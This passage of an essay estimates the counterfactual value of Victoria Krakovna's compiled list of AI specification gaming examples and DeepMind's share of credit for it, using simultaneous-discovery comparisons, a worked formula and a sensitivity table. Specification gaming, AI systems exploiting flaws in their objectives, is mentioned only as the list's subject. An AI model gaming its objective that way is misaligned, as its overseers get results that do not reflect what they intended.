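Averages can also mislead. Merton had modelled the number of independent discoverers with a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected if chance alone determines how many people make each discovery. Li and colleagues compared this model with several datasets and found a long tail, in which a few discoveries have far more discoverers than the model predicts. If projects attract an average of 1.6 potential substitutes over two years and chance alone causes the variation, a project has an 80 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − e^−1.6). If half of all projects attract an average of 3.2 and the rest attract none, the overall average is still 1.6, but the chance for a project picked at random falls to 48 percent. Whether the list was likely to have a substitute therefore depends on which sort of project it was, which an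 average across projects doesn't show.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries are perhaps the closest comparison, since they are also compilations. Merton noted that people had been drawing up short ones since the early nineteenth century or before. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 cases, and Merton complained four decades later that the subject had barely advanced since. His own collection had 264 cases. Dean Simonton's has 1,434 and took ten years of manual searching. Short lists appeared repeatedly, but decades passed between the long ones. This is only one example, and merging lists was much harder before the web, but it fits the view that people often start collections but rarely sustain them.

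Deciding what counts as a duplicate is another problem. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* quotes the opinion that energy conservation, a standard example of simultaneous discovery, was "not really" one. Similarly, if AI Impacts' page counts as another version of Krakovna's list, duplication had already happened before she published, but if only a merged, maintained list of specification gaming counts, hers is the only one known.

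Duplicates are also less valuable for lists than for discoveries. Merton defended repeated discoveries because they confirm a result and make people more likely to notice it. Copying an entry from one list to another does not confirm it, as the bicycle story shows. But separate collections can still reach different audiences. In spring 2018 the anthology reached readers who had never heard of Krakovna, and that advantage would have remained without a merged list.

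### A worked estimate

A simple formula can turn these judgements into a rough number. Let T be the period of interest and d the delay before a substitute appears, both in months. Let p be the probability that a substitute appears at all, and s the share of the original list's uses that it could serve. A substitute that arrives after d months is available for a fraction 1 − d/T of the period, so the expected loss without the list is

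loss = 1 − p × s × (1 − d/T).

This estimate uses assumed numbers, not measurements, and covers 24 months, roughly the time between the list and the 2020 DeepMind post. It uses an 80 percent chance that a substitute would have appeared after six months and served 70 percent of the list's uses. The substitute would have been available for 75 percent of the period, so its expected contribution is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.42, of the list's value. On these assumptions, the remaining 0.58, a little over half of what the list provided in its first two years, would have been missing without it.

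DeepMind's share is smaller because Krakovna might have made the list while working elsewhere. Let q be the probability that she would have, and assume that the list would have been just as useful. If q is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance that the list depended on DeepMind employing her. The loss without the list is 0.58, so DeepMind's share is 0.3 × 0.58, or about 0.17.

The table changes one input at a time.

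| Input changed | Loss without the list | DeepMind's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| p = 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| s = 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| d = 2 months | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| d = 12 months | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| q = 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| q = 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

The estimated loss without the list depends about equally on how likely a substitute was and how good it would have been, and somewhat less on how long it would have taken to appear. Even with no delay, the loss would be 0.44, because a substitute might not have appeared and would not have served every use. DeepMind's share depends by far the most on whether Krakovna would have made the list anyway. If every input takes the value least favourable to the list and to DeepMind, the loss is 0.22 and DeepMind's share is 1 percent. With the most favourable values, they are 0.92 and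 55 percent. These ranges are so wide that the starting estimates of 0.58 and 17 percent are useful mainly for showing how the inputs combine.

An 80 percent chance within two years is a generous assumption. It corresponds to about 55 percent a year, far above the 2 to 3 percent for ordinary papers. At 3 percent a year the loss rises to 0.97, and at 10 percent it is 0.90. The 80 percent figure is reasonable if a longer version of Gwern's page would count as a substitute. For a maintained list with a submission form, a chance nearer 40 percent within two years seems more realistic, which makes the loss about 0.8.

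The six-month delay is also a little optimistic. If a substitute had the same chance of appearing each month until one did, an 80 percent chance over two years implies an average wait of about nine months when one appears within that period, which raises the loss to 0.65. On the other hand, the formula assumes that uses were spread evenly over the two years, but much of the press attention came in November 2018, after a six-month delay would have ended. If only a tenth of the uses fell in the first six months, the loss would be 0.50.

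The formula also assumes that people without a merged list had nothing, although they had Gwern's and Irpan's collections and the anthology. Someone who only wanted a true story for a conversation could have found one there. If the existing collections would have served 40 percent of the uses, and the rest of the calculation applies to the other 60 percent, the loss falls from 0.58 to 0.35 and DeepMind's share from 0.17 to 0.10.

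Assuming that a list made elsewhere would have been just as useful lowers DeepMind's share of the credit. Without colleagues like Leike nearby, Krakovna might have received fewer cases, and Wired might have paid less attention to her. If her list would have served only 80 percent as many uses, DeepMind also gets credit for the missing 20 percent in the scenarios where she makes the list elsewhere, and its share rises to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.58, or 0.31. Most of the increase comes from the value of the company's name and contacts, for which there is little evidence. Three of her DeepMind co-authors supplied cases, but these make up only 11 percent of the saved copy, and the sites that spread the list in November 2018 didn't mention the company.
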